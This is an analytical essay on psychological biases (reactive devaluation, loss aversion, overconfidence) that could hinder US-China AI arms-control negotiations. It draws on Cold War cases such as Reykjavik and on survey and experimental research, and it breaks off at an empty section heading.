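Chinese officials talk about AI risk fairly often. The action plan that Li Qiang announced in 2025 calls for ensuring AI's "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". A 2024 party resolution proposed an oversight system for AI security. In February 2025, leading Chinese AI scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose framework calls for international cooperation to prevent substantial risks. The Wire China essay cites all this as evidence of a strong appetite for cooperation. Statements are easy to make, but founding institutions and drafting domestic rules takes some effort and gives Chinese safety specialists a position from which to argue.

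When Chinese officials talk about AI risk, they may not mean what an American safety researcher means. In a *People's Daily* article described by Transformer, China's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Several prominent scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. Someone who holds these views could sincerely want AI to be safe and still see no urgent need to limit the training of large models.

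The public record shows Chinese suspicion of American motives. In a 2012 study with the American scholar Kenneth Lieberthal, Wang Jisi of Peking University reported a strong belief in China that the United States wants to preserve its dominance and will try to hold China back. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of containing and suppressing China. Premier Li Qiang warned in 2025 that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons, which also suggests distrust.

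Transformer describes the Biden administration's chip controls as a containment strategy meant to slow China's progress, so Chinese officials who called them that correctly perceived the policy's effect and immediate aim. They may have been wrong about the motive. Several American officials feared what an authoritarian government would do with AGI, and a state will restrict a rival's chips out of fear much as it will out of a wish to dominate. Public speeches are not enough to establish which motive Chinese leaders privately believe in, because a leader who wants support for building a domestic chip industry has reason to stress the wish to dominate.

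### What the public thinks about military AI

Leaders also have to consider their publics. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 members of the public in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. The results do not show what any official believes.

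Respondents were more accepting of military AI than the debate about "killer robots" might suggest. The autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. Belief in AI's benefits was the best predictor of support. Each extra point of belief went with 0.45 more points of support for military AI, compared with 0.17 for hawkish views about force. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support.

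People who saw AI as riskier were more supportive of its military use, with each extra point of perceived risk associated with 0.10 more points of support. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. The security dilemma could explain this, if people reason that their own country should have AI because it is dangerous. The researchers also suggest that some respondents may simply regard AI as important and so rate both its risks and its uses highly. A single survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support for military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Trust or distrust of China made no clear difference in any of the nine countries, including Taiwan and the United States.

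## How negotiators judge a rival's proposals

Once talks begin, each government has to judge the rival's offers as well as its intentions. Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, can make a fair offer look poor. So can reactive devaluation, the tendency to rate a proposal lower because an adversary made it. Kahneman and Renshon included both in their argument that biases favour hawks.

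Bland and Ross (2008), in *Relational Barriers*, class the two as psychological barriers to agreement. They distinguish these from structural barriers, such as the need for one side to concede first, and from strategic barriers, such as bluffing for better terms. Fearon's problem of private information is a strategic barrier. A psychological barrier could prevent a deal even if nobody bluffed and both sides stood to gain.

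### An even trade that both sides refuse

In *Conflict Resolution* (1995), Kahneman and Amos Tversky imagined two countries bargaining over the missiles they aim at each other. Each country counts the missiles it gives up as a loss and those its rival gives up as a gain. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, each will want the other to scrap two missiles for every one of its own, and they cannot both get that.

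This can happen even when an equal cut would leave both countries safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would scrap 100 missiles. Each country values removing the rival's 100 at 12 points and keeping its own 100 at 8, because it fears the rival's missiles more than it feels reassured by its own. The last column assumes that values rise in proportion to the number of missiles.

| How a government weighs the trade | Rival's 100 missiles gone | Own 100 missiles gone | Total | Fewest rival missiles it will accept for 100 of its own |
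|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains and losses count equally | +12 | −8 | +4 | 67 |
| Losses count double | +12 | −16 | −4 | 134 |
| Losses count double, and the rival's offer loses a quarter of its value | +9 | −16 | −7 | 178 |

In the first row, both governments would sign, and each would accept somewhat less than equal terms. In the second row, both refuse a trade that would benefit them, and each thinks the other is asking too much. Reactive devaluation then widens the gap.

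Weighing losses twice as heavily as gains is realistic, at least for the choices that psychologists and economists usually study. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that the ratio was just under two on average. But many of those choices involved modest sums of money, and there is no comparable estimate for decisions about warheads.

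The effect also depends on what people count as theirs. Traders show little loss aversion over goods they hold in order to sell, so a government should find it easier to give up a missile it built as a bargaining chip than one it built to fight with. A limit on weapons that haven't been built yet may also feel like less of a loss, unless officials already think of them as theirs.

When two sides trade missiles, each may feel that it is giving up more than the other. Kahneman and Tversky thought that negotiators might get past this problem, because missiles are obviously symmetrical and the sides can agree to trade them one for one. But most concessions have no common unit. If one government offers to loosen its controls on chip exports and the other offers to admit inspectors to its data centres, each can easily believe that its own concession is larger. Bland and Ross describe the same problem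 in ceasefires, where the stronger party feels it has given up the chance to dictate terms and the weaker feels it has accepted humiliation and perhaps a lasting disadvantage.

### One plan and several authors

In January 1986, Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified records, the first stage would have halved strategic weapons over five to eight years and removed medium-range nuclear weapons from Europe. Britain, France and China would have joined from 1990 by freezing their arsenals.

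That year Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger, psychologists at Stanford University, used the plan in a street survey in the San Francisco Bay Area. Interviewers described the same deep cuts to every pedestrian but named different authors. When they named President Reagan, 90 per cent of respondents thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80 per cent when they named a group of unknown policy analysts and 44 per cent when they named Gorbachev (Ross, 1995, *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*).

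Ratings of the plan were 46 points lower when it was attributed to Gorbachev than when it was attributed to Reagan, and 36 points lower than when it was attributed to the analysts. Gorbachev's name therefore lowered the ratings much more than Reagan's name raised them. General doubt about whether Moscow would keep its word cannot easily explain the gap, since the Soviet Union would have been a party to the plan whoever had written it.

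Ross also reports a study of a dispute at Stanford, where students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies doing business in South Africa. The researchers described two compromises, selling certain shares at once or setting a deadline for selling all the shares if apartheid continued. Among students who heard that the university was about to adopt the deadline, 85 per cent called the immediate sale the bigger concession, compared with 40 per cent of those who heard that it was about to adopt the immediate sale and 69 per cent of those who heard neither. Students thus tended to rate a compromise lower when they expected the university to adopt it, which suggests that reactive devaluation does not require a foreign enemy.

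Ifat Maoz, Andrew Ward, Michael Katz and Lee Ross extended the test to a violent conflict in *Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002). Israeli Jews read a real peace plan that their own government had written, and rated it lower when told it was Palestinian than when told it was Israeli. Kahneman and Renshon describe a similar result with pro-Israel Americans, who thought a hypothetical plan was even-handed when it was attributed to Israelis and biased towards the Palestinians when it was attributed to Palestinians.

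A rival's reaction to a proposal can also change how people judge it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report saying that the Palestinians had either accepted or rejected a concession offered by Israel. Their opinion of the concession depended on which reaction they read about. Everyone knew that Israel had written the offer, so suspicion of the author cannot explain the difference.

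### Why a careful reader might discount the offer

None of these results proves that anyone reasoned badly. An adversary knows what its own proposal contains and has presumably written it to suit itself. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli opinion on a two-state solution, argues that people who are unsure what a proposal is worth can reasonably consider who supports it, and that the belief that what is good for an opponent is bad for oneself is "not necessarily irrational".

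Suppose a country would gain 10 points from a draft treaty that works as written, but lose 20 if the draft contains a loophole that nobody has noticed. An official puts the chance of a loophole at 5 per cent if her own government wrote the draft, 20 per cent if neutral analysts did and 40 per cent if the rival did. The draft is then worth 8.5, 4 and −2 points respectively. She therefore supports it if her government or neutral analysts wrote it and opposes it if the rival did, and her arithmetic is correct each time. A group of people reasoning this way could produce something like the survey's 90, 80 and 44 per cent.

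Edward Rowny, a retired general who had led the American delegation to the strategic arms talks, thought the 1986 plan was "obviously designed for its propaganda effect", as he recalled in *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, a briefing from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected to the terms on offer in Geneva. It argued that Moscow was using a 50 per cent cut in strategic forces as bait to stop Reagan's programme of space-based missile defences, and that the cuts protected areas of Soviet advantage and left American forces more vulnerable to a first strike. Unlike Rowny's objection, these could be checked against the text of the proposal, whoever had written it.

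Soviet officials could also object to American offers because of their content. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles. A paper by American intelligence analysts, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, found "strong and compelling reasons" for Moscow to reject proposals of that kind. Ballistic missiles carried well over 90 per cent of the Soviet Union's intercontinental nuclear weapons. On that analysis, the proposal's content alone could explain a Soviet refusal that might otherwise have looked like reactive devaluation, the tendency to value an offer less because a rival made it.

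*Negotiating Primacy* (2025) goes further, arguing that the United States used the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks to tip the nuclear balance in its favour. Both superpowers appealed to "strategic stability", roughly the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, but they disagreed about what it required in a treaty. On this account, the 1991 treaty reflected the American view and prepared the way for American military primacy. If so, any Soviet negotiator who suspected the Americans of using talk of stability to hide their pursuit of an advantage was right.

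Suspicion of the 1986 plan looks less sound in hindsight. The National Security Archive describes Gorbachev as strongly committed to a world without nuclear weapons. It also cites the view of Andrei Grachev, later his spokesman, that Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting deep cuts by adopting a plan drafted partly by Marshal Akhromeyev. Rowny, who saw the plan as propaganda, missed much of what Gorbachev intended. Those who complained about bait had identified a real obstacle, since Moscow was making an agreement on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to missile defence. Moscow later dropped that condition, and in 1987 the two governments signed a treaty eliminating their land-based medium-range missiles.

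Judging a proposal by who made it can mislead even a negotiator who is right about the rival. Floyd Spence, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, reasoned that the Russians would accept a SALT treaty only if it served their interests, and that it therefore could not serve America's. His conclusion follows only if every Soviet gain is an American loss, an assumption psychologists call a fixed-pie belief. That assumption fails in the missile trade above, where each side gains 4 points.

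Another error is to count the same evidence twice. A draft's authorship is a useful clue to flaws that a reader has not had time to look for. A pedestrian with a minute to spare needs that clue far more than a delegation with lawyers, weapons experts and several months. Suppose the delegation's review reduces the chance of a hidden loophole to 3 per cent. The draft is then worth 9.1 points, whoever wrote it. If the delegation still marks down the rival's version, it is penalising the draft again for faults it has already looked for. Officials therefore have less excuse than the public for rating a draft much lower because a rival wrote it.

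### How to isolate the bias

To measure reactive devaluation properly, an experimenter has to ensure that participants can't infer anything about a proposal's terms from who offers it. One way is to tell them that experts from both countries wrote the text together and then tossed a coin to decide which government would announce it. A participant who reasons well should then give the text the same rating whichever government announces it, so any difference in ratings is bias.

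The method would also show how much of an ordinary authorship effect comes from inference about the content. If naming the rival as the author lowered approval by 46 points, as in the 1986 survey, and naming it as the announcer of the coin toss lowered approval by 10, inference about the content would account for roughly 36 points. It would be worth checking that participants believed the coin story, since anyone who suspected a trick would still have a reason to discount the proposal.

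Researchers could run a less artificial version by telling all participants that both governments now support the text and varying only who proposed it first. Participants would then have the same information about support, though they might still infer from the first proposer whose interests shaped the terms. Researchers could also ask participants how likely they think a loophole is and compare their approval with what those estimates imply. This would identify someone who puts the risk at 5 per cent but rejects the plan as if it were 40. To detect bias in the estimates themselves, researchers would need to use texts in which they had planted a known number of loopholes.

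The same experimental designs would work for AI. Participants could read a draft US-Chinese cap on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) with full inspection terms. Experimenters could vary whether Beijing or Washington announced it, and how long participants had to study the terms. If people discount a rival's proposal mostly out of sensible caution, more time with a sound text should shrink the gap between how they judge the Beijing and Washington versions. If the gap remains after careful reading, better technical advice may not be enough to close it.

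Some evidence suggests that people do not automatically discount an adversary's gains. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* found that people can overcome the fixed-pie bias once they understand that a lopsided agreement will be hard to carry out. An adversary's satisfaction then becomes a reason to expect it to comply. The experiments in Grant (2022) suggest a more superficial influence, as the language negotiators used to present a peace proposal affected how favourable it seemed. Both results show that people's ratings of a proposal can change while its terms stay the same, but neither establishes how much of its own suspicion a government should discard.

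### Whether groups correct their members

Governments rarely leave treaty decisions to one person, and many critics of psychological theories have expected groups to filter out individual errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues (2022) tested this in three experiments with nearly 4,000 American adults, reported in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*. Some participants decided alone. Others decided in horizontal groups, whose members had equal standing, or in hierarchical groups, where one member had more authority, as a president does among advisers.

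The experiments covered reactive devaluation, intentionality bias and taking risks to avoid a loss, a tendency closely related to loss aversion. Many people would rather take an even chance of losing 100 or nothing than accept a certain loss of 40, although the gamble loses 50 on average. A leader who sees an arms agreement as a certain loss might likewise prefer to risk an arms race.

Kertzer and colleagues found that groups were just as susceptible to these biases as individuals. Diverse groups were about as biased as homogeneous ones and slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

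The reason may be that averaging reduces only the errors people do not share. Suppose five advisers each estimate the value of a rival's proposal. All of them undervalue it by 4 points because of who sent it, and each also makes a random error of typically 6 points in either direction. If the random errors are independent, averaging the five estimates reduces the typical random error to about 2.7 points but leaves the shared error at 4. Adding people of different ages or professions reduces the shared error only if they differ in that bias, and people of all ages and professions may distrust foreign adversaries.

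The result suggests that group discussion does little to keep individual misperceptions out of collective decisions. But the participants were strangers without staff or intelligence files, and they would not have to live with the consequences. A government can assign people to challenge a proposal's critics as well as its supporters, or have specialists examine it before they know who wrote it. Other researchers have found that some advisory arrangements give leaders more accurate assessments and less biased information, so the experiments are stronger evidence against relying on discussion alone than against designing institutions to reduce misperceptions.

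### From the public to officials

Almost all the participants in these experiments were students or ordinary members of the public. Officials might respond differently, because they have more knowledge and practice and because politics selects unusual people. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), by Joshua Kertzer, compared 162 pairs of treatments from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that elites responded much more like the public than political scientists tend to assume.

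He also examined 12 rounds of American opinion surveys on foreign policy, covering 43 years. Elites and the public often held different views, but many of the differences came from elites' demographic traits, such as education and sex, rather than their expertise. It is therefore reasonable to expect an effect found in the public to appear among officials too. The evidence is weaker for any one effect, because the pairs covered a wide range of political questions, and an average similarity across them could hide a real difference in how diplomats read an adversary's draft.

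Several studies have found that students and professionals make different decisions. In *Can We Generalize from Student Experiments to the Real World*, Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) gave students and military officers the same counterterrorism exercise. They found that the two groups decided differently and concluded that students are a poor stand-in for professionals.

Experience does not always make officials' decisions more rational. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with citizens of those countries. The politicians were more inclined to stick with a failing policy because they had already spent money on it, and more inclined to favour whichever option the researchers presented as the status quo. An arms agreement requires officials to abandon programmes they have paid for and to change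 the status quo, so both tendencies would make them less likely to accept one.

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which 102 people from policy and business, with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policymaking, played the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The experienced players rejected low offers more often than students or the general public did, and those with the most experience made even higher demands. Holding out for more may be sensible for someone who bargains for a living and needs a reputation for toughness. But in a single negotiation it could lead an official to refuse terms that were better than no agreement, which is what Larson means by a missed opportunity.

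These studies reach different conclusions about how much officials differ from the public, but they offer little evidence that holding office removes bias. Evidence of reactive devaluation is still much stronger among the public than among treaty negotiators.

### What advisers bring into the room

In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) studied real officials through archival records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They coded more than 2,500 decisions, from the naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 to Reagan's engagement with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. They then used biographical and career data in a machine-learning model to estimate how hawkish each of 1,134 participants was.

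Jost and colleagues found that the advisers' leanings affected the information they shared and the policies they recommended, even allowing for the office they held. Presidents were also more likely to choose conflict when hawks dominated the discussion. This held after accounting for the president's own hawkishness, and advisory groups did not simply mirror the president.

Advisers are not randomly assigned to presidents, so something else may explain the study's findings. A worsening crisis, for instance, might both bring more generals into the discussions and make force more likely. The study also estimates advisers' hawkishness from their backgrounds, which may not match their opinions. Hawkishness is also a disposition rather than a bias, so a hawk who advises against a treaty may have found a real loophole.

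Still, the result helps explain how two administrations might respond differently to the same proposal. Advisers decide which clauses to warn about and what motive to suggest for the offer, and the president usually hears this before settling on a view. Presidents can narrow the advice further by choosing who attends meetings. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson excluded Vice President Hubert Humphrey from deliberations on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation.

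## Overconfidence in estimates and forecasts

Officials considering an arms agreement have to estimate how likely the rival is to cheat, whether a new weapon will work and which side would gain more without a deal. Overconfidence means being more certain of such judgements than their accuracy warrants. Detecting it requires many forecasts, because one has to check calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements prove true. About nine in ten of the statements that a well-calibrated adviser rates at 90 per cent will be true.

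### A test of 1,894 officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, ran the largest published test of this kind on officials, reported in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025). The 1,894 participants came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were studying at the Canadian Forces College, the NATO Defense College, the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School or the US National War College. Nearly three quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians, such as foreign ministry and intelligence agency staff.

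Each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others concerned future events, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Between 2015 and 2023 Friedman collected 63,130 judgements.

Statements that the officials rated 90 per cent likely were true 58 per cent of the time. Even when officials claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups that took the survey were overconfident, about as much as members of the public who took one version of it online. Some participants answered in the verbal terms that American intelligence agencies use, and 32 per cent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. The officials did worse on forecasts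 than on facts, although the forecasts may have been harder.

Friedman measured the effect of overconfidence with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. On statements that are true 58 per cent of the time, an official who always says 90 per cent scores 0.58 × 0.1² + 0.42 × 0.9², or about 0.35. One who always says 50 per cent, which expresses no knowledge either way, scores 0.25, and one who correctly says 58 per cent scores about 0.24. Compared with always saying 50 per cent, claiming to be nearly sure therefore worsens the score far more than giving the correct probability improves it.

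The average score across the survey was 0.280, and 68 per cent of participants would have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question. The officials were good at telling which statements were more likely to be true, but they lost the benefit of this knowledge by overstating how much they knew. Of these officials, 96 per cent would have scored better if they had been less certain about every answer.

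The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that a claim they were asked about was true. In an experiment within the survey, some estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two average answers should add up to about 100 per cent. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110 per cent on average, and the total was above 100 per cent for 244 of the questions. Friedman suggests that people find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false.

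He thinks this may have contributed to an intelligence failure in 2002, when American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium. Iraq was using them for conventional rockets. Analysts who estimate the chance of a weapons programme may settle on a higher figure than those who divide 100 per cent among the possible uses of the tubes.

### What two minutes of training changed

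Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short account of how overconfident earlier participants had been, which they spent about two minutes on before starting the survey. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who had not seen the account. That is a clear gain for so little effort, but the trained officials would have done better still, scoring 0.25, if they had answered 50 per cent to every question. The training closed about two fifths of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25.

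About 91 per cent of the gain from training came from greater caution. Trained officials moved their answers closer to 50 per cent, which helps people who are overconfident but would hurt people who are already too cautious. In *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (2024), Kelly and Mandel observed both effects in the same 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, whom they tested on the populations of cities before and after a commercial course lasting three to four hours. The analysts were overconfident before the course when they gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure contained the right number, and they were better calibrated after it. But they were already underconfident when they judged true-or-false statements, and they became more so because the course had mainly taught them to be less confident.

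### Analysts who were too cautious

Professional forecasts can differ greatly from survey answers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian government intelligence reports on the Middle East and Africa, written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50 per cent in 94 per cent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Their main fault was underconfidence. For events they rated 75 per cent likely, 90 per cent would have been more accurate. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

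Easy questions might account for some of this success, since it is usually safe to predict that two countries will not go to war in the next six months. But the analysts were more underconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and also on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes think accountability is the most likely reason. The analysts had to defend each forecast to a manager and often to other experts, and they knew that a mistake on an important question would have serious consequences.

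Friedman's participants answered quickly, on subjects someone else had chosen, and had little to lose by being wrong. His results are therefore evidence about officials' intuitions, as he acknowledges, and an organisation may correct or even overcorrect those intuitions. The Canadian results come from one government's specialists, who mostly wrote about what they knew. Negotiations involve both quick intuitions and careful estimates. A specialist's careful estimate may go to a president who, like many of the leaders Yarhi-Milo studied, trusts a personal impression more.

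Excessive caution can also prevent agreements. If an intelligence agency says it is 75 per cent sure that it could detect cheating when its record justifies 90 per cent, a government may reject a treaty that it could have monitored well enough.

American estimates of which countries wanted nuclear weapons began badly and then improved. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 judgements made between 1957 and 1966 and found that nearly 80 per cent were correct. The paper's online appendix reports that judgements analysts rated 75 per cent likely in 1957 and 1958 came true only 35 per cent of the time. From 1960 to 1966, such judgements came true 76 per cent of the time, which is almost perfect calibration. The early figure rests on only 17 judgements, but analysts were also wrong about more than half of the 14 judgements they treated as certain in those years.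 They repeatedly expected countries such as Sweden, Japan and West Germany to seek the bomb.

The analysts' early overconfidence did not last, and Miller concludes that they learned from their early failures. He finds that other explanations fit poorly. The improvement came before President Kennedy made proliferation a higher priority, the new Corona spy satellites were used mostly over other countries, and the analysts did not protect themselves with vaguer language. But his own explanation also has a difficulty. The estimates covered the next ten years by default, so in 1960 analysts could not yet have known how many of their 1957 forecasts would turn out. They may have learned from better reporting on what foreign governments intended.

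Those early errors would not necessarily have discouraged arms control, because a government that expects many new nuclear powers has more reason to want a treaty to stop them. Overconfidence is most likely to block an agreement when officials are too sure that they can do well without one.

### Leaders whom nobody contradicts

If accountability keeps analysts cautious, leaders who answer to nobody should be more prone to overconfidence. In *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, McDermott (2026) argues this of personalist leaders, who hold power personally and face few institutional limits. She says they choose advisers for loyalty over competence and seldom hear that they are wrong. Boldness may also have helped them win power, which would teach them to trust their instincts.

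Her main example is Vladimir Putin, who she says expected the 2022 invasion of Ukraine to be over in three days. She considers this an example of both overconfidence and the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take and what they will cost. She also discusses the illusion of validity, which is excessive faith in a prediction because the evidence for it forms a coherent story. She thinks new military technology makes such errors more likely because there are few past cases to learn from and most leaders do not understand the technology well.

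The argument is plausible but largely untested. McDermott reviews existing psychological research, most of which concerns ordinary people, and does not compare the forecasts of personalist leaders with those of other leaders. Several of her examples come from a democracy, including Jimmy Carter's decision to hold the decisive meetings on the 1980 hostage rescue in Iran when Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state who opposed it, could not attend. Friedman's survey does not test the argument either, because it covers officials below the top level and includes nobody from Russia or China. Testing it properly would require forecasts that both kinds of leader had recorded before the event, which personalist leaders are unlikely to provide.

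### When both sides expect to win

Fearon's bargaining model of war also applies to a race. Suppose two governments can either share a prize worth 100 or race for it at a cost of 20 each, with only one winner. A government that expects to win with probability 0.8 values the race at 0.8 × 100 − 20, or 60, so it will refuse any smaller share. If both governments expect this, they demand at least 120 between them, and no division of the prize can satisfy both. Scholars call this mutual optimism. At least one government must be overestimating its chances, because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

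| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Cost each side expects | Smallest share each will accept | Total demanded | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 30 | 60 | Yes |
| 60% | 20 | 40 | 80 | Yes |
| 80% | 20 | 60 | 120 | No |
| 60% | 5 | 55 | 110 | No |

Mild optimism does not prevent a deal here, because a deal saves the two sides 40 in racing costs. Some division will suit both as long as their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 per cent. The average total in Friedman's paired questions was 110 per cent, well below that limit. But two governments that were each 90 per cent sure of winning would demand 70 apiece, and no division could satisfy both. If each cut its estimate to 58 per cent, the rate at which statements given 90 per cent confidence were true in the survey, each would accept 38 and they could reach a deal.

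The last row of the table shows the effect of the planning fallacy. Both governments are only slightly optimistic about winning, but they expect the race to cost 5 instead of 20, so they see little to gain from avoiding it and no longer make a deal.

Fearon pointed out that private information can produce the same optimism without any bias. The survey adds evidence that officials can be much too confident even when they have no private information to mislead them.

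Better calibration does not always favour agreement, however. In the earlier assurance game example, a government should restrain itself only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. An official who is 90 per cent sure that the rival will show restraint will choose restraint too. If better calibration lowers her estimate to 58 per cent, she will choose to race. An official who starts at 10 per cent might move up to 32, the rate at which statements rated at 10 per cent were true, but he would still race. Correcting both officials would therefore lose one agreement without gaining another. With inspections that give early warning of cheating, the threshold falls to one half, and the official at 58 per cent would again choose restraint. Officials who know how uncertain their judgements are have more reason to want verification.

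### Reykjavik and the missile shield

On 12 October 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their countries' nuclear weapons, but failed because of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme of space-based missile defences. These defences did not exist at the time. In a television address after the summit, Reagan described SDI as something "we're trying to develop".

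The two sides had agreed on much by then. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) contains their rival drafts. Both drafts would have halved strategic weapons in five years and kept the two countries in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement limiting missile defences, for ten years. In the second five years, the Soviet draft would have eliminated all remaining strategic weapons, while the American draft would have eliminated all ballistic missiles. Reagan then asked whether they might eliminate every nuclear weapon, and Gorbachev was willing.

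Reagan and Gorbachev could not agree on where the United States could test its missile defences. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to laboratories for ten years. Reagan wanted to allow whatever testing the ABM Treaty permitted, and the two governments disagreed about what that was. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, which comes from the Soviet record, Gorbachev offers to sign within two minutes if Reagan will accept the limit. Reagan asks whether Gorbachev will really turn down a historic opportunity "for the sake of one word". The meeting ended soon afterwards.

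The transcript does not show that Reagan was certain the shield would work, which weakens the case for blaming his refusal on faith in an unproven technology. He compared the shield to a gas mask, to keep in case somebody rebuilt the missiles, and said that future leaders might find it too expensive to deploy. He was firmer that research sometimes has to leave the laboratory. Jack Matlock, a member of Reagan's staff, is among those who have attributed the refusal to a mistaken belief that the laboratory limit would damage the programme.

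Gorbachev also took the shield seriously. He said that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test in space and be ready to deploy in ten years. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Primary Sources* describes a Soviet fear that successful tests could lead to offensive weapons in space. Reagan hoped for the same technical success that Gorbachev feared, which differs from mutual optimism, in which each side expects to win. If both had thought success very unlikely within ten years, Reagan would have given up little by accepting the laboratory limit and Gorbachev would have gained little from it, so either could have given way.

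The United States had no missile shield in space by 1996, but that does not prove that either man was overconfident, since even a small chance of success could matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that disarmament meant a gain of 4 points for Moscow if the shield failed, but a loss of 100 if the Americans obtained a decisive advantage in space. A 5 per cent chance of that loss would be enough to make refusal sensible, because the expected loss (0.05 × 100 = 5) would exceed the expected gain (0.95 × 4 = 3.8).

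Politics may explain Reagan's refusal better than any forecast does. He told Gorbachev that he had promised the American people not to give up SDI, that his critics would say he had capitulated, and that accepting would hurt him badly at home. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning of 1972 ABM Pact*, Secretary of State George Shultz gave reporters a legal reason, saying that the Soviets were trying to change the treaty, not merely to interpret it. A president could have held either position while privately expecting the technology to fail. Overconfidence about missile defence probably made the dispute worse, but we cannot tell from the record of the meeting whether a more accurate forecast would have saved the agreement.

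### What officials say about winning the AI race

Two governments may each expect to lead in AI, which could produce the mutual optimism that was missing at Reykjavik. McDermott warns that conflict becomes more likely when both sides think their technology is superior. In the public statements and plans from 2025 and 2026 described earlier, the American government talked openly of winning, while Chinese leaders sounded more worried about being shut out.

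None of this shows what odds either government privately gives itself. American talk of winning may express a goal rather than a forecast, and even a government unsure of winning has reason to sound confident, since confidence attracts allies and investment. Chinese modesty may also be tactical. Testing for mutual optimism would require each government's private estimate of its chances, with a date and a definition of winning.

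How governments define winning the AI race could matter more than how they estimate their chances. In the worked example only one government can win, so two governments that are each 80 per cent sure of winning cannot both be right. But Washington might define winning as having the most capable model, while Beijing might define it as using AI in the most factories. Both could then be 80 per cent sure and well calibrated, and they would have less to fight over than their talk of a race suggests.

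## What negotiators know about the technology

Officials can be honest about their uncertainty and still not understand the technology they are negotiating about. They may not know how it works, may not foresee where it will lead, or may not be able to tell which expert to believe, and each of these problems needs a different kind of help.

In Moscow, Kissinger made a mistake about Soviet silos because he did not know how the technology worked. He could have avoided it by telephoning members of his own delegation who knew the answer. Predicting a weapon's consequences is harder than learning how it works, because the most important ones may depend on what a rival does with it years later.

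Good advice can be worthless to an official who cannot judge experts. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether satellites could detect a certain kind of cheating. One adviser is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the better adviser is right with probability (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6), or about 86 per cent. An official who cannot tell which adviser is better has only an even chance of choosing the right answer.

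### Multiple warheads and the 1972 agreement

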